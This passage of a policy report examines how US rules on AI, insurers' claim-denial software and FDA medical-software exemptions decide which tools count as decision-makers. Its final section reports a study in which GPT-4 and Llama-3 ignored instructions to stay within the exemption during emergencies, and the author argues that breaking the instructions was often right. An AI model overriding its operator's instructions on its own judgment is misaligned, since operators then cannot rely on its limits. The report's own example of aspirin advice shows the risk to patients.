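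The word "principal" still excludes many uses of AI. OMB acknowledges in a footnote that AI used within a high-impact process is not itself high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. Elsewhere in the memo, OMB accepts that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision, or when the people involved do not know how much it influenced them. But the mandatory duties apply only when the output is a principal basis for the decision.

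The two countries therefore treat some common tools quite differently.

| Tool | Canada's directive | US memo of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of an applicant's file for the deciding official | Covered | High-impact if the summary is a principal basis for the decision |
| Translation of an interview that directly informs a decision | Probably covered, as information for an official | Presumed high-impact |
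| Fraud warnings from rules that staff wrote using their own judgment | Covered | Not AI, so not high-impact |
| Small pilot on real applicants | Covered | Exempt from the minimum practices under certain conditions |

"Covered" means less in Canada than "high-impact" does in the United States, because a Canadian department may complete the questionnaire and end up at Level I, the lowest level. The United States treats translation more strictly than the European Commission, which would exempt a translation tool in a benefits office. The American approach is sensible because a bad translation can cause an applicant to lose her case.

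Chinook would probably be outside the American memo if it works as IRCC describes, because OMB excludes systems whose behaviour depends only on rules that people defined. The claim that a tool is not AI can therefore determine whether it is covered in the United States, but not in Canada.

### Presumptions, determinations and waivers

OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in fifteen listed categories, including benefits applications, the detection of benefits fraud, federal hiring, patient diagnosis, and risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country. An agency can still decide that a system in one of these categories is not high-impact. An official must explain the decision in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can overrule it and must give the explanation to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary with its justification.

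The presumption is useful because it makes the agency explain itself where harm is most likely, but the memo describes it in two ways. Section 4 treats the listed categories as "automatically presumed" to be high-impact, which would require the agency to explain in writing why it wants to leave out any listed system. Section 6 applies the presumption only to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. Disagreements between the agency and its critics are usually about whether a system is a principal basis.

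If an agency used a tool to summarize disability claims, Section 4 would require it to explain in writing why the summary is not a principal basis for the official's decision. Under a literal reading of Section 6, the agency could reach that conclusion informally and never trigger the presumption, so the public would see no explanation. Section 4 is the better guide because it sets out the procedure, and OMB would have little need for written determinations if the literal reading of Section 6 were correct. OMB could remove the doubt by deleting a few words from Section 6.

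A waiver instead keeps the system in the high-impact tier but excuses the agency from one or more duties. The Chief AI Officer must assess the specific system and find that a duty would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within thirty days and recertify it every year.

An agency that wants to avoid the duties therefore has a reason to prefer a determination, which removes all of them at once. OMB does not require annual renewal of a determination, although the officer may revisit it at any time. The officer has mixed incentives, since the same person must promote AI adoption and check claims that a system does not need safeguards. Publication is the main protection against a lenient officer because it shows outsiders the agency's argument, which they could test by asking how officials use the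 output.

Pilots have a separate exemption. To qualify, a pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer must certify it, and people should be able to opt in or out where possible. This lets an agency learn from a small trial before it does a full assessment. But a wrong decision during a pilot may harm an applicant as much as one made later, which is presumably why Canada's directive covers pilots that affect real clients.

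### Changes in the American inventories

Most U.S. federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. The Defense Department does not have to list individual uses, and intelligence agencies are exempt. The inventories let readers follow a system's label over time, but a fall in the number of top-tier systems can have several causes.

Suppose an agency listed 20 rights-impacting and 10 safety-impacting uses under the 2024 memo, with four uses in both categories. Its next inventory merges the categories and lists 22 high-impact uses. The top tier has shrunk by four, from 26 uses to 22. Adding the two original counts makes the drop look like eight, because it counts the four shared uses twice.

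The other four could have left for quite different reasons:

| What happened | Cause of the change |
|---|---|
| The agency deleted a duplicate entry | Better reporting |
| It retired a tool | Changed system |
| A tool that recommended refusals now only finds documents | Changed system |
| A tool works as before, but the agency now says it is not a principal basis | New judgment about the same system |

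Only the last would be a sign of boundary drift. The new definition would not explain it well, because both memos use the principal-basis test. If anything, the wording is now slightly broader, since the effect on a person must be "significant" instead of "similarly significant". The agency might be correcting an earlier mistake or trying to avoid the duties. Its published determination should help show which, particularly if it cites evidence of how officials use the tool and doesn't just repeat that a person makes the final decision.

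An agency can also remove a system from public view by treating it as part of a national security system, which the 2024 memo did not cover. Some public commenters on the draft memo worried that agencies could use a trivial security purpose to shield AI for immigration or law enforcement (summarized in OMB, 2024). Such a reclassification would leave no determination to read, so a researcher would have to find the systems missing from the new inventory and ask the agency what happened to each one.

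## Health insurers' prediction tools as guides or as coverage decisions

A US agency can avoid the strictest AI duties by finding that a tool is not a principal basis for its decisions. Private health insurers make a similar argument about the Medicare benefits they run for the government. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for those over 65, now belong to privately run Medicare Advantage plans. Insurers say their software only supports staff and that doctors make every decision to refuse care on medical grounds. Patients suing two of the largest insurers say the software made those decisions.

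### Clerical checks and medical necessity

Before an insurer pays for care, it checks clerical matters, such as whether the patient was insured on the date of care and whether the billing code exists. It may also assess whether the care is medically necessary, which depends on the patient's condition. It can do this before treatment (prior authorization), during a stay in a facility (continued-stay review) or when the bill arrives.

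Two refusals by the insurer Cigna show the difference between a clerical check and a medical judgment. By Amanda Bredlow's account, Cigna refused her claim because its procedure code was "missing or invalid", which a clerk could see without knowing anything about her health. Cigna also refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with persistent bone pain, saying it was not "medically necessary". Judging that properly required knowing why his own doctor had ordered the test.

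Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before it is denied on medical grounds. According to ProPublica, a nurse typically screens the claim first, and former executives said that processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars. Paying for an inexpensive test was often cheaper than denying it, so an insurer could save money by making the medical review more like a clerical check.

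### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for each. Software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on a claim against the list. If they match, Cigna can pay automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, for sign-off.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director had refused 121,000. Former employees said the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening patient files.

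Doctors spend 100 hours on 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, they would spend 25,000 hours, the work of roughly 75 full-time doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more doctors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews never deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna later called the article "misleading and inflammatory" in court.

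Comparing two codes is clerical work, but PxDx uses the comparison to reach a medical conclusion. Whoever wrote the list made the medical judgment in advance for every patient. Using a list makes decisions consistent and can catch unnecessary tests, but it cannot account for a reason that isn't in the codes. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to check for one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

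The savings seem to depend on skipping the individual review. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nervous system test to the list and expected that this would lead it to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A full medical review can cost more than that.

### What the court has decided about PxDx

Bredlow and five other patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge held that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the ...".

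In this ruling, the judge interpreted the plans but did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. At that stage a judge must assume that the patients' allegations, including the 1.2-second figure, are true.

The judge made one factual finding, that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six patients suing over it, including Bredlow. Cigna had submitted a sworn statement saying so, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. Even with lawyers, patients evidently find it hard to tell which tool their insurer used to deny their claims.

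In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. That admission makes PxDx hard to describe as purely clerical, whatever the technology is called. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The schedule set a trial for November 2027. Patients in Connecticut have brought a second class action over PxDx.

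### nH Predict

nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group owns both the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, and naviHealth, the company behind the tool. When somebody enters a skilled nursing facility after a stroke or a fall, the tool uses the records of similar patients to estimate the length of stay, how much the person will recover and what help they will need at home.

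UnitedHealth Group states in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. By its account, coordinators who cannot establish that care is necessary refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who decide from the patient's records and Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. It also says nH Predict's forecast helps families arrange equipment or home care in time.

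The company also acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies. It adds that coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgment and that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway.

The review schedule can affect the outcome even if the doctor never sees the forecast. Suppose a doctor ends coverage at one review in five. A patient whose only review is on day 21 has a 20% chance of losing coverage by then. If a short forecast leads the coordinator to schedule reviews on days 14, 17 and 20, the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. These figures are invented and assume that the reviews are independent, but they show how the forecast could shorten some patients' stays even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate in every detail.

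### Allegations and findings in the Lokken case

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage. The complaint, as quoted by the law firm AGG, alleges that the company knew the model had "a 90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

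*Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) describes the alleged 90% figure as the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. It does not measure how often the forecasts were wrong. By the plaintiffs' numbers, 20 of every 10,000 refused patients would appeal and 18 would win. The other 9,980 would not appeal, and their cases might have been equally good or much weaker.

In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Patients can therefore sue over what the insurer promised but not over whether using nH Predict broke Medicare's rules, so an insurer that promised less about who decides would be harder to sue.

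The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), from March, required UnitedHealth to disclose much more than it had wanted to. The list includes:

- policies for care after hospital since January 2017, before the company used the tool;
- documents on the tool's goals and on whether the company designed it to supplant doctors' decisions;
- savings the company expected from buying naviHealth;
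- performance and disciplinary records of coordinators and medical directors;
- the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI review board.

The company could keep the source code and underlying data secret. The staff records are probably more useful, because they could show whether managers penalised coordinators whose patients stayed longer than forecast. The court expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

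The patients' lawsuit against UnitedHealth was still open in the autumn. In August, the company was trying to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). In late September, Potter (2026) wrote in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the patients had survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information.

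Some documents about the tool had already become public through Congress. *Refusal of Recovery* (U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024), a report by the Democratic majority's staff, describes a naviHealth forecast of 16.6 days for one patient in a nursing facility. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17. The patient arrived on 3 June 2019, when, according to the company, naviHealth did not yet work for UnitedHealthcare, so another insurer was presumably involved. The forecast could also have matched the end of coverage in this case because it was right. The evidence that forecasts decided coverage would be stronger if coverage regularly ended on the forecast day for patients whose notes showed that they still needed daily care.

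The staff also found a 2022 presentation in which a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth told them the document was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions.

### Denial rates before and after automation

The best-known figures on refusals come from the same report and cover prior authorization requests for care in nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals.

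| Year | Requests UnitedHealthcare refused | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | naviHealth began some work for the insurer in July, by UnitedHealth's account |
| 2020 | 10.9% | UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth |
| 2021 | 16.3% | A company committee considered two automation tools |
| 2022 | 22.7% | naviHealth's first full year managing this care, by the Senate staff's account |

The insurer's refusal rate for nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6%, while its rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

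The timing makes automation a plausible cause, but several things changed at once, including the contractor. The two accounts of when naviHealth took over differ by more than a year. The figures measure refused admissions, while the Lokken patients complain mainly about coverage that ended during a stay.

Other insurers provide a rough comparison. CVS's refusal rate stayed fairly stable while the company introduced AI to reduce spending on nursing facilities. Humana's refusal rate for long-term hospitals rose 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of such care. The staff could not establish how far Humana used automation. Apparently, an insurer can automate without refusing a larger share of requests, and it can also refuse more because of the instructions it gives its reviewers.

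Refusal rates are also high where UnitedHealth does not use nH Predict. The court in Minnesota accepted, on the evidence before it, that the company does not use the tool for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals. MedCity News (2026) reports that in June 2024 the company refused 66% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals and 71% of requests for long-term hospitals. The tool may still contribute to refusals in nursing facilities, but these rates show that the company can refuse most requests without its forecasts.

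The most direct evidence of an effect on coverage decisions concerns another UnitedHealthcare tool, which sorted requests into those to approve automatically and those to send to staff. According to committee minutes, reviews became faster and refusals more frequent in early tests. The reason given in the minutes is that reviewers found evidence they had previously missed, so some or all of the extra refusals may have been correct. The Senate staff note that clinicians still made the refusals, so the tool seems to have changed what they decided.

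The health department's inspector general studied a later period, June 2024. KFF reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of requests for nursing facilities, that patients or providers appealed 18% of those refusals, and that insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. At least 17% of all the refusals (0.18 × 0.95) were therefore reversed. This suggests poor initial decisions, though KFF points out that insurers may also reverse refusals to avoid an independent review that could hurt their quality ratings. DistilINFO, a health news site, puts the reversal rate for naviHealth's refusals at 97%. nH Predict cannot explain those figures if UnitedHealth is right that coordinators stopped using it for prior authorization in May 2023.

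### Federal and state rules on who decides

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage from January 2024. Insurers must apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and base medical necessity decisions on the individual patient. A physician or another suitable health professional must review any refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

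In February 2024 guidance, CMS applied this to algorithms. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. Someone must first reassess the patient's condition. This requirement addresses almost exactly the practice alleged in Lokken, but it does not stop a forecast from influencing when or how often reassessments happen.

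When Cigna was using PxDx, California already required a licensed clinician to make medical refusals, and Cigna argued that its system complied because doctors approved or denied the claims. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, also bars the software from relying solely on data about groups of patients and from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna would gain little by showing that PxDx is not an algorithm.

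Other states have since passed laws with different tests. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", but exempts administrative support and fraud detection. The exemption gives insurers a reason to describe a tool as administrative, much as the EU's filter does for providers. Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical refusal individually and exercise independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

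State laws leave out many patients. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 generally does not apply when Medicare Advantage plans use nH Predict. States also have little power over employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan.

### Whether a clinician's decision closes the gap

A rule that only names the person who must refuse does not close the gap, because a doctor can sign whatever the software selects.

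Rules on what the doctor must consider have more effect. No one can weigh a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so a system that worked as ProPublica described would clearly break SB 1120. Such rules also make mass refusals expensive, which may protect patients better than the wording of the rules does. If a proper review of a claim for the nerve test costs more than the $135 saved by refusing it, an insurer has little reason to refuse.

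A doctor who spends five minutes on each file is much harder to check, because her signature looks the same however she read it. Experiments can test whether people judge independently after seeing a recommendation. A regulator could learn more by having doctors decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output, then comparing their refusal rate with their usual rate.

Even that would miss earlier effects. These laws mostly let software approve care on its own, which is sensible because patients benefit from fast approvals. But software that approves some requests also determines which patients a doctor scrutinises. The Senate staff recommended that CMS extend its rules for the committees that oversee insurers' reviews, because reviewers may feel pressure to "rubber-stamp" the software's output even when it can only approve requests. Device regulation might require evidence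 that such a tool is accurate, but an accurate forecast can still be a bad reason to end someone's care.

### Medicare's own trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely requires prior authorization. In January 2026, CMS began testing AI-assisted prior authorization in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called WISeR, is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers a limited set of services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and certain knee operations.

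Technology companies review the requests. Their software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can recommend not paying. A provider can treat the patient without submitting a request, but the claim then goes through a medical review before Medicare pays.

CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for quality measures. If the share were 10%, a company would earn $2,000 by refusing a $20,000 procedure and nothing by approving it. The clinician who is supposed to check the software works for the company that profits from the refusal. The quality adjustment may offset some of this incentive, and paying for useless operations also harms patients and taxpayers. CMS could make the check more independent by sending a sample of proposed refusals to doctors whom it pays a fixed fee, and by publishing how often those doctors disagree with the refusals.

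## Medical software in the United States as advice or as a regulated device

In the United States, software that doctors and nurses use in patient care may count as a medical device. If it does, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually has to clear it before sale, and its maker must run a quality system and report patient harm. Software that only advises a doctor may be exempt from these requirements if the doctor can check the basis for the advice.

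### What Congress excluded

Section 520(o) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets the boundary by listing software functions that are not devices. The U.S. Congress added the section in December 2016 through the *21st Century Cures Act*. Citeline's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs* reported shortly before the vote that industry lobbyists were "delighted".

One exclusion covers administrative support of a health care facility. Congress's examples include billing, appointment schedules, admissions, predictions of future costs from old claims, and "determination of health benefit eligibility". The last of these is a consequential decision for the patient, yet it sits in the same list as the appointment calendar. (An insurer is not obviously a health care facility, so it is unclear whether a tool like nH Predict would qualify.)

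Another exclusion covers decision support for health care professionals. The software must meet four criteria:

- it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline;
- it supports or provides recommendations to a professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
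- it enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

FDA can bring decision-support software back under device rules if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely. It must publish its evidence and take comments for at least 30 days. Congress did not give FDA this power over administrative software, which is also exempt from the four criteria that decision-support software must meet. For example, a clinic's software might predict which patients will miss their appointments and double-book their slots. A patient who turns up may wait longer for treatment, but the law does not require that anyone be able to check the prediction. FDA keeps its authority over any software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of devices, but a booking system is unlikely to meet them.

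### Whether a doctor can check the reasoning

New York City's test of influence is how much weight an employer gives a score, and California's is whether a competent person reviewed it. Congress's fourth criterion is instead whether the software gives the professional the means to check it. A tool could therefore shape nearly every treatment decision in a clinic and stay exempt, as long as its maker shows the reasons and intends doctors to use their own judgment.

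In one of FDA's examples, software reads a patient's records and latest mammogram report and lists options for follow-up. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. FDA still considers it a device, because the doctor cannot see which information it used, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or why it made its recommendation. The same algorithm would apparently be exempt if the maker documented it properly and showed the main factors behind each patient's recommendation.

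That is a useful incentive, because doctors get better information without a long review. But much of what FDA recommends disclosing is about the tool in general, such as how its maker tested it. This can help a doctor decide whether to trust the tool at all. To find out whether it is wrong about a particular patient, she has to go back to the patient's records, and the criterion does not require her to do so.

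### The 2022 guidance and the 2026 revision

FDA has twice changed where it draws the line between advice and a regulated device, while the wording of the four criteria stayed the same. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the final guidance of September 2022 significantly narrowed the exemption compared with a 2019 draft. FDA then loosened its interpretation on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January.

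The table compares the September 2022 text, as transcribed in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), with the corrected January text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). It covers software that meets the other criteria.

| Software for a doctor | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments, not urgent | Exempt | Exempt |
| One recommended antibiotic | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is appropriate |
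| Score for the risk of future cardiovascular events | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| The same score for the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
| Sepsis alarm | Device | Device |

In 2022, the FDA based its strict approach on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. It reasoned that a doctor is more likely to accept a suggestion when it is the only one shown than when it is part of a list. It therefore decided that single recommendations and risk scores direct doctors rather than support them.

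Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion in 2026, so it remains a device in law, but FDA has announced that it will not enforce the rules against some of this software. This is an unusual kind of boundary drift, because the software stays in the heavier tier but the duties no longer have much practical force. A later administration could resume enforcement without asking Congress.

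There is a good argument for the change. If only one antibiotic suits a patient, a maker that adds two worse ones to qualify for the exemption makes its product more dangerous. However, in practice the maker decides during design when only one option is appropriate, which is close to the judgment the doctor is supposed to make independently.

FDA also changed how it treats urgency. In 2022, software for time-critical decisions failed both the third and fourth criteria. FDA now links urgency mainly to the fourth, because a doctor in an emergency has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. This should make little difference to urgent tools, because they still fail a criterion and FDA's leniency toward single recommendations applies only to software that meets the other criteria.

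The 2022 guidance's examples of devices included any software that identifies patients with possible opioid addiction from their medical information, family history, prescriptions and geographical data. FDA removed this example from the 2026 text but did not move it to the exempt list. Makers of such software and patients would both want to know whether it still counts as a device, because a mistaken flag could lead a doctor to refuse someone pain relief.

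Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions not in the statute and held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). They had a point about risk scores, which the statute does not mention. But FDA revised the guidance without inviting public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of that size in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026).

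### A sepsis warning under both versions

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. Suppose a hospital's software reads every patient's record each hour. It calculates that a woman recovering from surgery has a 30% chance of developing sepsis within 24 hours and alerts her nurse.

Under the 2022 text, this software failed the third criterion because it produced a risk score and an urgent alarm about a specific disease. It also failed the fourth, because the nurse had too little time to examine the basis for the alarm. It might have failed the first as well, because FDA treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern. Under the 2026 text, a risk score alone is no longer enough to make FDA enforce the device rules, but an urgent alarm is. FDA lists sepsis alerts as devices in both versions.

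The maker could try to avoid regulation as a device by redesigning the product. It could replace the alarm with a column in the patient list, use vital signs that nurses record at ordinary visits, and forecast the risk of infection over 90 days. In one of its examples, FDA accepts a 90-day forecast of the risk of death and complications after a lung transplant, but that tool helps doctors plan before the operation. FDA considers software a device if it predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements, so a longer forecast may not be enough.

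The example does not cover periods between 24 hours and 90 days. If the column showed the risk over seven days, a nurse might respond to a high number as quickly as to an alarm. The maker could describe the column as planning information, and FDA would have to decide whether nurses have time to check it.

### Sepsis scores that hospitals used without clearance

Hospitals used sepsis software long before FDA cleared any. MedTech Dive reported in 2022 that FDA had not cleared the tool from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. A 2021 study found that the tool performed worse than advertised. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) reports that many such tools ran as general decision support without FDA review.

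Some of this was probably honest uncertainty. An expert told MedTech Dive that people distinguished diagnosing sepsis from predicting it, and were not sure that predicting it made software a device. FDA removed most of that doubt in its 2022 guidance by naming sepsis alerts as an example of a device. Yet University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) still described Epic's model as widely used. This looks more like a failure to apply the line than a flaw in its wording. FDA's guidance is not binding, and an alert already built into a hospital's records system is easy to leave running.

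The Michigan researchers also found signs that Epic's model partly repeats what doctors already suspect. If a doctor orders tests because she is worried about sepsis, those orders enter the record and can raise the score. The model then looks accurate but gives her little new information. A clear list of inputs, of the kind FDA wants for exempt software, would help a doctor notice this, but measuring how much of the score came from her own orders takes a study.

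### What FDA has cleared since

The FDA authorised the first sepsis device, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, on 2 April 2024 (FDA, 2024). It authorised the second, from Bayesian Health, on 30 April 2026. *FDA Product Code SAK*, a page in a database of device clearances, listed only these two in May 2026.

The two tools do rather different jobs. ImmunoScore uses up to 22 pieces of information to produce one score for a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Bayesian's software uses 115 and keeps checking every adult patient, whether or not anybody suspects sepsis. It displays "Sepsis Risk High" in the patient's record and summarises factors that may have contributed. FDA (2026) cleared it through a procedure that requires a maker to show its product is substantially equivalent to an existing device, in this case ImmunoScore.

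Bayesian instructs staff not to rely solely on the flag when judging whether a patient has sepsis. Companies often cite such warnings to argue that their tools need no special rules. Here the warning did not change the tier, because a doctor can read it and still lack the time to check the software.

Clearance also has commercial advantages. BioSpace's *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance for Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* reports that clearance put the product in a better position for extra Medicare payments to hospitals from October 2026. Such payments may persuade more makers to seek review than the remote prospect of enforcement does.

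### Faster tools and untested ones

Supporters of the exclusion can point to how long review takes. The two sepsis products waited an average of 377 days for a decision, according to the database. A year's delay makes little sense for a reminder that a diabetic patient is due for a blood test, or for a warning that two drugs interact. A doctor can check either in a minute against a guideline or a drug label, and patients miss the benefit while hospitals wait.

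If the tool is good, the delay also leads to preventable deaths. Before its clearance, Bayesian had published studies involving about 750,000 patients that, according to MedCity News, showed earlier detection and lower mortality. James Leo, a physician at the hospital group MemorialCare, told MedCity News that mortality fell by 3.6 percentage points when staff engaged with the flag. That figure is limited evidence of the tool's effect, because staff may engage more readily when patients are easier to help.

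Critics can reply that Bayesian chose to do those studies, while another maker could sell an exempt tool without doing any. Hospitals used Epic's model widely although its performance disappointed outside researchers. FDA does not review an application before an exempt tool is sold, and it may receive no reports of harm afterwards. Doctors may also fail to notice when a tool misses a patient, because it then gives them nothing to check.

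Device status does not guarantee good evidence either. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* describes a study of the 1,357 AI devices that FDA had cleared by December 2025. Researchers had tested only three to see whether they improved patients' health. A maker can rely on equivalence to an earlier device for clearance, so weak evidence for one product can carry over to the next. Suchi Saria, Bayesian's founder, calls clearance "only the floor". The figures support her view, though she has a commercial interest in high standards now that her company has met one.

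FDA therefore has more options than either side suggests. It could leave simple reminders exempt and ask makers of influential exempt tools to publish how well those tools performed after sale. Under the current statute, FDA can only recommend publication unless it finds that serious harm is likely.

### Language models told to stay within the exemption

All of this assumes software has a stable function. But a general language model can recite a guideline in one answer and tell a doctor which drug to inject in the next. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep two models' output within the exemption.

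They used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They began each conversation by telling the model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that FDA had not authorised it, and that it must therefore support professionals without replacing or directing their judgment. They specifically warned it against giving a particular diagnosis or treatment in urgent cases.

The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care and then on an emergency. The five emergencies were cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, stroke and opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as an intern who did not know what to do and pleaded for help. They ran each scenario five times per model, so each percentage below is based on 25 answers. They also repeated everything with 48 examples from FDA's 2022 guidance added to the instructions.

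| Request | GPT-4, device-like answers | Llama-3, device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, with FDA's examples | 68% | 76% |

Adding the examples did not change the overall rates for emergencies. The researchers did not need the intern's plea for GPT-4, because GPT-4's responses had already violated its instructions every time. In a few of the preventive cases, Llama-3 began a device-like answer and then replaced it with a refusal.

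The instructions worked for routine questions but failed when the patient was in danger, which is where FDA's line matters most. But breaking them was often right, because a model that refused to answer might have let the patient die. The answers included advice to call an ambulance and to give naloxone for an overdose, which bystanders are supposed to do.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their list of selected answers. In that list, Llama-3 recommends aspirin for the allergic reaction, the stroke and the overdose. These answers support their case for regulation better than their judgment does, because aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose and can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

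The percentages describe two models that are now far behind the best ones, so they are not reliable estimates for 2026. Newer models may follow such instructions more closely or be more willing to help in an emergency. FDA's revision does not undermine the main result, because urgent advice still fails the fourth criterion, though some single recommendations about routine care would now matter less.

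The study also measured the models' output, but device status depends on the use the maker intends. Weissman and colleagues explain that FDA does not regulate most general models because their providers disclaim medical use. Similarly, a provider that consistently bans the use of its chatbot for hiring can keep it out of the EU's high-risk tier. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that health care providers increasingly use general models for clinical decisions despite the disclaimers.

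Medical disclaimers have nearly disappeared from language models' answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of outputs in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. A provider can keep the disclaimer in its terms of service, where it helps to establish the intended use, but the person reading the answer never sees it.

### One chatbot with several functions

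Suppose a hospital doctor uses a chatbot during one shift. She asks what the guidelines recommend for pneumonia, which is reference information and can be exempt. She then describes a stable patient and asks which antibiotic to prescribe. If only one antibiotic is suitable, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. An hour later the patient is confused and her blood pressure is falling, and the doctor asks what to do. Supporting this urgent decision is a device function. If she uploads the chest X-ray, the chatbot also fails the first criterion for exemption. Later she asks it to prepare the bill, which is an administrative function.

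The change came from the patient's condition and what the doctor typed, not from a software update. A chatbot in a European benefits office can also move from looking up facts to assessing a claim, but there the user asks for a different kind of help. The doctor could ask the same question about the same patient twice, and only the urgency would differ.

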